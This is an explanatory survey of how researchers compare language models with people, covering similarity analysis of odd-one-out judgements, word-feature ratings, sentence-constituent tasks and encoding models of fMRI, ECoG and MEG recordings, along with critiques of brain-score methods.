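RSA compares the distances between items within each system, so researchers don't have to match the parts of a model with the parts of a person. A model may represent a strawberry as thousands of numbers, while a brain scan gives activity at many points, and nobody knows which number corresponds to which point. But researchers can calculate how far the strawberry is from the lime within each system. Doing this for every pair of items produces one table per system, and the tables have the same size and layout. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) note in *Representational geometry* that a direct comparison would need a map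 between the units, which is hard to establish and usually takes a separate set of data. A table can also come from behaviour alone, and the MRC CBU, a neuroscience unit in Cambridge, lists dissimilarity ratings, reaction times and how often people confuse two things as possible sources.

In *Measuring Alignment between Human and Artificial Intelligence with Representational Similarity Analysis*, Ogg and Wolmetz (2024) had models rate the similarity of word pairs on a scale from 0 to 100, using 67 words such as "apple" and "hand". GPT-4's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.70 and GPT-3.5's at 0.46. They also simulated several participants by giving the models different surnames and titles. GPT-4's simulated participants agreed with one another more than real people did. Other researchers found the same lack of variety with questionnaires and games.

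### Learning dimensions from odd-one-out choices

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, looked for the dimensions behind such tables. They used the odd-one-out task with 1,854 everyday objects, which can form 1.06 billion sets of three. They gave the models the roughly 4.7 million sets (0.44%) that people had judged in an earlier study. GPT-3.5 received the objects' names and short descriptions, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received pictures, as the people had.

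From each set of choices, an algorithm learns an embedding, which gives every object a weight on each of several dimensions. The similarity s of two objects is the sum of the products of their weights. For objects i, j and k,

chance that k is the odd one out = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_ij) + exp(s_ik) + exp(s_jk))

For example, suppose the strawberry and the lime each have a weight of 1.5 on "fruit", and the strawberry and the fire engine each have a weight of 1 on "red". All other weights are 0. The similarities are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 for the two fruits, 1 for the two red things and 0 for the lime and the fire engine. The fire engine is then the odd one out with a probability of

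9.49 / (9.49 + 2.72 + 1) = 0.72

and the lime with a probability of 0.21. The algorithm starts with random weights and adjusts them to make the actual choices more probable. It allows no negative weights and penalises large ones, so most objects end up with weight on only a few dimensions. This makes the dimensions easier to name.

Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each of the two models to match the earlier human result, after finding that predictions stopped improving at about 60. The shared number therefore isn't evidence that the models are similar to people.

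Ten of the researchers looked at the objects with the highest weights on each dimension and suggested labels such as "animal-related" or "food-related". A single label clearly described 60 of GPT-3.5's dimensions, 57 of Gemini's and 62 of people's. The researchers found no themes in dimensions they derived from random data, so the labels probably reflect something real, even though it is easy to find a theme in almost any set of pictures.

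They then tested the embeddings on choices the algorithm had not seen. To estimate the noise ceiling for the models, they repeated 1,000 sets of three at least 14 times each and measured how consistent the choices were.

| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new choices | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Noise ceiling | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Accuracy as a share of the ceiling | 87.1% | 85.9% | 95.4% |
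| The same share after subtracting chance (33.3%) from both | 74% | 74% | 91% |

Each embedding predicts the choices of the system it came from. Gemini's 85.9% therefore measures how well 66 dimensions summarise Gemini's own judgements, not how well Gemini predicts people. The third row also overstates how well the embeddings fit the models, because random guessing would already reach 51% of GPT-3.5's ceiling. The last row corrects for this and suggests that the dimensions miss about a quarter of what is predictable in the models' choices.

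### Which dimensions people and models share

Du and colleagues compared the embeddings by correlating each model dimension with each human dimension across the objects. They found that 42 of Gemini's 66 dimensions and 31 of GPT-3.5's correlated above 0.4 with at least one human dimension. This is a fairly loose standard, since two dimensions that correlate at 0.4 share only 16% of their variance.

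The similarity judgements of both people and models had dimensions for animals, food, technology and transport. People's judgements also had separate dimensions for white, red and black, and for shapes such as tubes and spheres. The models' judgements had dimensions for narrower categories, including vegetables, headwear and livestock. People know what vegetables are, but they may judge them as part of a broader food dimension.

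The test partly explains the missing colours. GPT-3.5 was given a general description of each kind of object, which wouldn't mention that the mug in the picture was red. Du and colleagues found that descriptions of the actual pictures brought language models closer to people. The descriptions can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini was given the pictures and still had no separate dimension for red or black, although it had several for shape and spatial layout.

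Removing one dimension at a time shows how much a choice depends on each. In the strawberry example, removing "red" lowers the chance that the lime is the odd one out from 21% to 9%. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues had used this method on vision networks in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024). Du and colleagues used it to explain disagreements and found, for instance, that people sometimes chose by colour where GPT-3.5 chose by a quality such as protectiveness. They also examined SimCLR, a network trained only on images, which had the opposite weakness and learned almost no dimensions based on meaning.

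### The same dimensions in brain scans

Du and colleagues next checked whether the embeddings resembled patterns of brain activity. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) data, which track brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, from four people who had each looked at thousands of photographs of everyday scenes. Nobody had made odd-one-out judgements about these photographs, so the researchers estimated each photograph's weights using features from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images.

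They used RSA to compare each embedding's table of dissimilarities with tables from small regions across the brain. GPT-3.5's embedding scored about 60% as high as the human embedding, and Gemini's about 85%. The match was clearest in regions that respond to faces, bodies and places.

With an encoding model, which predicts activity at each point in the brain from the dimensions, GPT-3.5's embedding reached 90% of the human embedding's score, and Gemini's nearly equalled the human score. One likely reason for the difference is that an encoding model can give each dimension a new weight, whereas RSA uses the existing weights. GPT-3.5's embedding may contain much of the right information but in the wrong proportions.

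Some of the similarity between the three embeddings could come from CLIP, because all three were linked to the photographs through it. But CLIP is unlikely to explain all of it, because an embedding made from CLIP's features matched the brain less well than the human and Gemini embeddings did.

### Internal distances and stated choices

Researchers who build a table from a model's internal features must also choose a measure of distance. *THINGSvision*, a program for extracting such features, offers several. Suppose a model represents one object as the vector (1, 2) and another as (2, 4). The Euclidean distance between them is √5 ≈ 2.24, but the cosine distance, which compares only the vectors' directions, is 0.

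Du and colleagues compared internal distances with stated choices for two open models, using 48 objects:

| Source of the model's table | Qwen2-VL | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out choices | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Cosine distance between internal features | 0.42 | 0.49 |

The values are correlations with the human table. Qwen2-VL's choices are much closer to people's than Llama's are, but Llama's internal features are slightly closer than Qwen2-VL's. The comparison isn't quite fair to Qwen2-VL, because its features came only from the part that processes images, while its choices came from the whole model. Still, a researcher who used only one of these measures would not have seen that the other reverses the ranking.

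### Words about the senses and the body

The missing colour dimensions raise the older question of how much of a concept someone can learn from language alone. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales that people had already used. Seven scales covered general qualities such as pleasantness and size, six covered the senses (for example, how much people experience a flower by smelling it), and five covered actions with parts of the body.

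Xu and colleagues compared each model's ratings with those of individual people, using the agreement between two people as the benchmark. A model passed a comparison if there was no evidence that it agreed with a person less than another person would. Models passed 16 of 28 comparisons for the general qualities, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for actions. All six passes for the senses and actions were GPT-4's.

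This benchmark is easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose each person's ratings combine a shared opinion with personal quirks, and two people's ratings correlate at 0.36. A rater who gave only the shared opinion would correlate with each person at √0.36 = 0.60, far above the benchmark. A model that has learned the average opinion from text should therefore exceed the benchmark on every scale, so failures on the scales for the senses and actions are more informative than successes on the others.

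Using RSA across the scales, Xu and colleagues describe similarity as declining from general qualities to the senses and then to actions, but the pattern differed between the GPT and Google models. For the two GPT models, the average correlation with people was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the general qualities, and about 0.21 lower for actions. For the Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both the senses and actions. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* also reports weaker alignment on the senses, in a different group of models.

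Training on images may help. GPT-3.5 learned from text alone, while GPT-4 also learned from images, and the scales that improved most between them were those that people associate with vision. The strength of that association explained 70% of the variation in improvement across scales, compared with 26% between PaLM and Gemini. But GPT-4 and Gemini also differ from the earlier models in other ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of images.

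### Rating words and describing them freely

In *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?*, Hagihara and Miyazawa (2026) had GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama 3.1 models rate 695 early-learned words on 21 features. All four models' ratings correlated above 0.82 with people's for concreteness, how easily a word brings an image to mind, and how easily the body can interact with what it names. For arousal (how exciting or calming a word feels), the correlations were below 0.45. Agreement was also poor for iconicity (whether a word sounds like what it means, as "zigzag" arguably does).

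The result for arousal seems to conflict with that of Xu and colleagues, who found that all four of their models agreed with individual people about arousal more than people agreed with one another. The two studies used different words, models and human ratings, and Hagihara and Miyazawa compared their models with ratings averaged over many people. Early words may also cover a narrower range of arousal, which would lower the correlation.

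Even a high correlation can hide differences within a group of words. People rated "in" and "more" as more concrete than "of" and "because", but the models rated nearly all such grammatical words as abstract. This difference would not have appeared in a list of only nouns. Some models also used the rating scale differently while keeping the words in roughly the human order. *Does artificial intelligence understand word impressions like humans do?* (University of Osaka, 2026) reports that some models exaggerated the link between certain features of a word and the age at which children learn it. Researchers who replaced human ratings with a model's could therefore overestimate such effects.

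The gap is much larger when nobody tells the model which quality to consider. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) compared 21 models on two kinds of task. In the first, the models rated nouns on 14 scales such as colour, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76 on average, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.87.

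In the second, the models listed four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract words. For "art", people might think of a colourful painting, a feeling of awe, a favourite concert or a related word such as "creativity". The researchers sorted the answers into four categories: senses and movement, emotions and internal states, social life, and verbal associations. For each category, they checked whether the words that drew many such answers from people also did so from models. The best average correlation was 0.38, against a human ceiling of 0.97.

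The models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and internal states. They resembled one another more than they resembled people. Larger models were better at the ratings but not reliably better at the free lists.

The human data for the lists came from German words, and the models received English translations, which might account for part of the gap. But a second listing experiment, with different words and categories, gave almost the same result (0.37 against 0.92). On 93 words that appeared in both the rating and listing tasks, models reached 78.4% of the human ceiling when rating and 31.8% when listing, so the choice of words doesn't explain the contrast either. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recognise these qualities when asked about them but don't bring them up as people do.

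In an earlier study, *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues used three standard techniques to estimate how people and a version of GPT-3 organise concepts. The estimated structure was consistent across techniques for people, but for the model it depended on the task. Describing a model's concepts from a single task is therefore risky, even if that task supplies many judgements.

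### How people and ChatGPT divide sentences

Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024), in *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation*, applied similar reasoning to grammar. They tested whether people and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) use constituents without being asked to. Constituents are groups of words that form a unit in a sentence, and smaller ones can sit inside larger ones. Participants read that John has a special way of speaking and shortens "She had an idea" to "she had". They then guessed what he would say for "We put some orders together". The answer "We put together" removes a constituent, "some orders", while "We put some" removes "orders together", which isn't a constituent.

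Both people and ChatGPT removed whole constituents more often than expected by chance, in English and in Chinese. A small neural network given only the words' properties and positions needed about 50 examples to do this as often as people and ChatGPT did after one, so those simple cues probably don't explain the result.

People and ChatGPT also changed their rule in the same way between languages. In some trials, the example removed a noun phrase directly after a verb, and the new sentence had a phrase like "for the future" after its verb. In English, people and ChatGPT more often removed all of "for the future", which has the same position in the syntax tree as the noun phrase removed in the example. In Chinese, they slightly more often removed only the equivalent of "the future", which is also a noun phrase. Native Chinese speakers followed the English pattern when they did the task in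 English.

The rates for people and ChatGPT could still differ widely. With sentences matched for structure in the two languages, people removed a constituent 93% of the time in English and 97% in Chinese. ChatGPT did so 87% of the time in English but only 43% in Chinese, though even that was above chance.

Liu and colleagues reconstructed the whole tree for a sentence by pairing it with many different examples. Suppose that in 1,000 trials with "John found the cat", participants remove "the cat" 530 times, "found the cat" 440 times and "John found" 30 times. A tree that groups "found" with "the cat" has the first two strings as units, so it accounts for 97% of the removals. A tree that groups "John" with "found" has "John found" and "the cat" as units, so it accounts for only 56%. The best trees accounted for about 80% of the removals for both people and ChatGPT, and they overlapped with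 linguists' trees more than would be expected by chance. The final version of the study, quoted in Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring*, has 372 participants and reports the same preference for constituents.

Liu and colleagues also used ambiguous sentences in which only one grouping made sense. Native English speakers' removals showed no reliable sign of following the sensible grouping, and ChatGPT's slightly favoured the implausible one. Fluent second-language speakers did follow the meaning to some extent, so how closely ChatGPT resembles people on this task depends partly on whether it is compared with native or second-language speakers.

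## Brain recordings

Brain recordings let researchers compare language models with people who are only reading or listening, without having to rate or choose anything. Most of these comparisons focus on the language network, a set of areas mainly on the left side of the brain. As AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Language to Cognition*, these areas respond strongly to sentences but only weakly to made-up words, and they are not much involved in music or arithmetic. People with damage confined to them can lose language but still reason and do mathematics. A model's fit to activity in these areas may therefore be evidence about how people process language, but not about thought in general.

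Functional MRI, which Du and colleagues used with photographs, typically takes an image every couple of seconds. Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses electrodes on the surface of the brain, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures magnetic fields outside the head. Both are fast enough to follow single words.

### How an encoding model works

An encoding model is a regression that predicts brain activity from a language model's internal states. Researchers build and test one in four steps:

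1. People read or hear a text while a scanner records activity at thousands of small points in the brain, called voxels.
2. The researchers run the same text through a language model and save the numbers that one of its layers computes. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 48 layers with 1,600 of these numbers, or units, in each.
3. For every voxel, a regression finds how much weight to give each unit.
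4. The researchers use the weights to predict activity for text they held back, and correlate the predictions with the recordings.

For one voxel, the prediction is

activity = w₁ × unit 1 + w₂ × unit 2 + … + w₁₆₀₀ × unit 1,600

*Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* used recordings of 304 people listening to stories and fitted a separate regression for each voxel in each person.

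Testing on held-back text is essential because a regression with 1,600 weights and only a few hundred sentences can match the recordings it was fitted to almost perfectly, even if the units contain only random numbers. Most researchers also use ridge regression, which penalises large weights, to reduce this overfitting.

### Dividing by the noise ceiling

Even a perfect model of language processing could not predict a recording exactly, because the signal also contains scanner noise and activity unrelated to the text. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, often by checking how well other people's recordings predict one person's. They then calculate

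normalised score = correlation on held-back text / noise ceiling

If the correlation is 0.064 and the ceiling is 0.20, the normalised score is 0.064 / 0.20 = 0.32, or 32% of the ceiling. The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so a score of 32% means the model explains about 10% of the predictable variation (0.32²). It explains 0.4% of all the variation in the recording (0.064²).

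The ceiling is also only an estimate. Other people's recordings are noisy too, so a language model can predict a person's activity better than those recordings do. AlKhamissi and colleagues report normalised scores for a small model, SmolLM2-360M, of up to 1.14 on one dataset and no more than 0.05 on another. Normalised scores from different studies are hard to compare because estimates of the ceiling vary. For the two experiments in the first dataset, AlKhamissi and colleagues estimated ceilings of 0.086 and 0.144, whereas an earlier study had estimated 0.32 for the whole dataset. A correlation of 0.10 would be 31% of the earlier ceiling, but 116% or 69% of the later ones.

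### The study that linked brains with next-word prediction

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known comparison. It tested 43 models, from simple lists of word meanings to GPT-2 XL, on three existing datasets. Schrimpf's group also uses this method in Brain-Score, its system for comparing models on many brain datasets. Researchers often call a model's result a "brain score".

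| Dataset | Participants and text | Noise ceiling | GPT-2 XL, share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 (fMRI) | 10 people read short passages | 0.32 | Close to 100% |
| Fedorenko2016 (ECoG) | 5 people read 52 separate sentences | 0.17 | Close to 100% |
| Blank2014 (fMRI) | 5 people listened to 8 stories | 0.20 | 32% |

GPT-2 XL fit the recordings best overall. Across the models, brain scores correlated at 0.44 with how well a model predicted the next word, but not with its performance on other language tasks. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction. They also found that models scored well above chance before any training, and suggested that the networks' design was already somewhat brain-like.

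### Neighbouring sentences in the training and test data

Brain activity has slow fluctuations, so two recordings made a few seconds apart tend to be similar whatever the person is reading. This matters when researchers choose which sentences to hold out for testing. Schrimpf and colleagues shuffled the sentences, so a test sentence often came from the same passage as sentences used to fit the regression. If a voxel happened to be unusually active throughout a passage, its activity during the first, second and fourth sentences would reveal much of its activity during the third.

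In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues tested how much this helps by building a baseline with no information about language. The baseline gives neighbouring sentences in a passage similar numbers, and sentences from different passages unrelated numbers. With shuffled sentences, it beat GPT-2 XL in both experiments of the Pereira dataset. It accounted for 82% of the variation that GPT-2 XL explained in one experiment and 63% in the other.

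When the researchers held back whole passages instead, the baseline could predict nothing and GPT-2 XL's scores fell. Its early and late layers had looked most brain-like with shuffled sentences, but now its middle layers fitted best. Shuffling therefore raises some layers' scores more than others, which can reverse a conclusion about which part of a model resembles the brain.

The baseline's success doesn't mean that all the activity it predicted was unrelated to language. Sentences in the same passage share a topic as well as being close together in time, as the same group points out in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026). A shuffled test can't separate the effects of topic and timing.

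### Sentence length, position and word meaning

Feghhi and colleagues then held back whole passages and asked how much of GPT-2 XL's remaining fit simpler features could explain. Suppose GPT-2 XL explains 4% of the variation in a voxel, the simple features explain 3.4%, and both together explain 4.2%. GPT-2 XL adds only 0.8 points to what the simple features explain, so they account for

1 − 0.8 / 4 = 80%

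of its fit. The table shows the actual figures for the Pereira dataset as the researchers added more features.

| Features | Experiment with 384 sentences | Experiment with 243 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Also word meanings, regardless of context | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Also the meaning of each word in its context | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Also sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

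The second row shows that most of GPT-2 XL's fit can come from information about which words people read, which leaves little evidence that the model and the brain combine words in the same way. This doesn't show that the fit is an illusion, because a brain has to respond to word meanings to understand a sentence. Length and position, by contrast, reveal little about how people understand language.

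The result for untrained networks is more damaging to the original claim. Sentence length and position accounted for 98.4% of an untrained GPT-2 XL's fit in one experiment and 100% in the other. An untrained network can contain this information by accident. Its units have a slightly positive average output, so when researchers add up the outputs for every word, longer sentences get larger totals. The network also adds a fixed set of random numbers for each position in the text, which makes its outputs more similar for sentences at the same position.

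Hadidi and colleagues extended the analysis to 45 models and all three datasets. Position, word count and, for the Pereira dataset, word meanings accounted for more than 80% of GPT-2 XL's fit in each dataset. Adding GPT-2 XL to these features significantly improved predictions in about 3.4% of voxels in the Pereira dataset, 4.7% of electrodes and none of the brain regions in the story dataset.

Among the models that use context, better next-word prediction also did not reliably go with a better brain fit. The link was significant only when the comparison included the simple word-meaning models, which are bad at predicting both words and brain recordings.

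These datasets are small, which puts a regression with 1,600 predictors at a disadvantage against one with a handful. Position may also be a proxy for something linguistic. In the ECoG dataset, activity rises from word to word as people build up the meaning of a sentence, and a feature that only counts words would predict that rise. The results with simple features mean that these recordings can't establish much about GPT-2 XL, but the brain may still respond to more than length and position.

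### What the defenders reply

In *Open reviews* (2025), the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase reviewed an earlier version of Hadidi and colleagues' work. He accepted the criticism of shuffled sentences but worried that readers would apply it to the whole field. Many other groups had already held back continuous stretches of text or whole stories. Hadidi and colleagues agree in the published version, where they found that only one of 28 studies using other datasets had shuffled.

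Nastase also objected that the three datasets have few participants and mostly short or artificial texts, and that the analysis covers only areas that respond strongly to all sentences. If a voxel's activity is equally high for every sentence, a model has little variation to predict.

Larger studies do find a link with next-word prediction. In *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (2022), Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King trained 32 network designs and tested each at 100 stages of training. Brain scores correlated with word-prediction accuracy at 0.57 in fMRI and 0.77 in MEG. These correlations include networks that had barely begun to learn, so they mainly show that learning language improves the fit. A correlation among fully trained models, which Schrimpf and colleagues had compared, would be a separate finding.

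A link wouldn't prove that the brain works by prediction, either. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* proposes that models trained to predict words may fit brain recordings because they discover generally useful features of language. A system that learned the same features for another purpose could fit equally well.

Other evidence ties the fit more closely to language. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that correlations with fMRI still hold with fewer model features and with a different similarity measure, and that they are specific to models trained on human language. *Deep language algorithms predict semantic comprehension from brain activity* reports that GPT-2's fit correlated with how well 101 listeners understood the stories. Attention could explain part of that correlation, since a listener whose mind wanders will understand less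 of the story, and their brain activity will also follow it less closely.

The best evidence comes from predictions about new sentences. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a GPT-based encoding model identified sentences that should produce especially high or low activity in the language network. The sentences had the expected effect in new participants, which slow fluctuations in the original recordings can't explain. However, activity depended most on how surprising and well-formed a sentence was, and a model could estimate both without processing sentences as people do.

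Much stricter tests have produced a negative result. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) analysed three other datasets and required a model to beat both simple features and the best of several controls, such as random numbers or the model's own features shifted in time. None of 414 comparisons passed, but only 35 had a positive correlation between predicted and actual brain activity. There was therefore very little fit for the controls to explain, so the result is weaker evidence about studies that start from a clear fit. Some of Jia's other requirements were also hard to meet. In one dataset, even recordings from another person's brain failed a test of whether two systems have the same pattern of similarities to different brain areas.

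### Whether larger and more capable models fit better

Schrimpf and colleagues found that larger models fitted brain recordings better. Ren, Jin and colleagues (2024) reported the same for 23 models in *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?*, using representational similarity analysis. Similarity to the brain was also higher with more training data and with post-training.

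AlKhamissi and colleagues suspected that part of the larger models' advantage came from having more units per layer, which gives the regression more numbers to work with. They therefore took 128 units from each of eight Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They chose the units that best distinguished sentences from non-words, the same comparison neuroscientists use to locate the language network in a person's brain.

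With the number of units held equal, model size no longer predicted brain fit, and the average score fell from the 1-billion-parameter model to the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The disagreement with Ren and colleagues may partly come from the measure, because AlKhamissi and colleagues found that similarity analysis was worse than regression at distinguishing real text from random strings.

They also tested each model at 34 points during its training, which covered about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Brain fit hardly changed over the first 128 million tokens, then rose sharply, peaked at between 2 and 8 billion, and levelled off or declined. Scores on grammar tests followed a similar course, while scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning kept rising long after brain fit had stopped improving.

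Models' next-word prediction and their fit to brain recordings improved together up to about 2 billion training tokens, then the relationship faded. This helps explain the conflicting results on next-word prediction, because a study that includes early stages of training will find a strong link, while one that compares only finished models may find none.

Untrained models had about half the brain fit of trained ones in this study, even when the researchers held back whole topics for testing. AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute this to the way the networks combine information across words. But Hadidi and colleagues found that word position explains most of an untrained network's score, which would also explain why networks that track position did best here.

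More recent work supports the connection with grammar. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) finds that encoding models start to predict the left side of the brain better than the right at the same time in training as the language model gains grammatical ability. The change doesn't coincide with improvement on any of four tests of understanding and using language in the world. The result also held in two other languages.

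*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reverses the usual approach by training models to predict brain activity badly while keeping their ability to model the same text. The models became worse at language tasks, especially those involving meaning and grammar, and the paper concludes that language models need brain alignment to perform well. That conclusion may be too strong. Brain activity reflects word meaning and sentence structure, so training that removes whatever predicts it will probably also remove information that any language system needs.

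The fit may not have reached its limit. On most datasets, AlKhamissi and colleagues' models were still well below the noise ceiling. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* found that, in recordings of people following stories, models mainly miss social and emotional content and physical common sense. Extra training on these subjects improved GPT-2 XL's fit. Training on specific subjects may therefore help even after further general training has stopped doing so.

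### Centaur's fit to brain activity

Binz and colleagues tested whether training on human behaviour has a similar effect. They compared how well two models fit brain recordings: Centaur, which they had trained on choices from psychology experiments, and the Llama model it came from. The recordings came from five people who had each read 1,000 sentences in a scanner. Each sentence had six words and stood alone, so neither sentence length nor position in a passage could produce the fit.

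Pooled over layers, Centaur's correlation was higher than Llama's (β = 0.007, 95% confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013). The direction of the difference was consistent across layers, but the difference was not significant in any single layer.

The gain of 0.007 is very small, little more than 1% of the most a model could achieve, given the noise ceiling of 0.559 that AlKhamissi and colleagues report for the same dataset. The lower end of the interval is almost zero, and the layers are not independent tests, since they all predict the same recordings from the same five people. Binz and colleagues mainly wanted to check that training on behaviour had not damaged the fit to brain activity in an unrelated task. The result is much better evidence for that than for the claim that Centaur became more brain-like.

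### Why a good linear fit is weak evidence of a shared process

A regression can find information that a model doesn't represent in the way the brain does. Suppose a voxel's activity equals the number of words in a sentence, n. A model has two units, and q is some quantity with no counterpart in the brain:

unit 1 = n + 3q

unit 2 = q

The regression gives unit 1 a weight of 1 and unit 2 a weight of −3, so its prediction is n + 3q − 3q = n. The fit is perfect, although neither unit tracks sentence length by itself. The score also doesn't penalise the model for containing q, so a model could contain a great deal that the brain lacks and still predict the brain perfectly.

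Two systems with identical information may have computed it differently. One could count the words one by one, while another could subtract the first word's position from the last word's and add one. Both would get the same number, n, and an encoding model only has access to such results.

Avitan and Golan (2025) tested a related problem in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, with 20 vision models and 4.5 million odd-one-out judgements. They used each model in turn to generate artificial judgements, then fitted all 20 models to them. The best-fitting model wasn't always the one that had produced the judgements. With brain recordings, the true process is unknown and may not be among the candidate models.

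Experiments that interfere with a model can provide better evidence. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes a study of 18 language models in which disabling the units that respond selectively to language reduced performance on language tests far more than disabling random units. The selective units also fitted the human language network better. Damage to that network has a similar effect in people. This shows that both systems have specialised parts, but those parts could still work differently.

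Researchers also lack a detailed account of the brain's steps in processing language to compare with a model's. In vision, they could check a network's layers against a known sequence of brain areas. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) argues that nobody understands the stages of language processing well enough to do the same, so researchers have no agreed standard for telling a shared mechanism from a superficial correlation.
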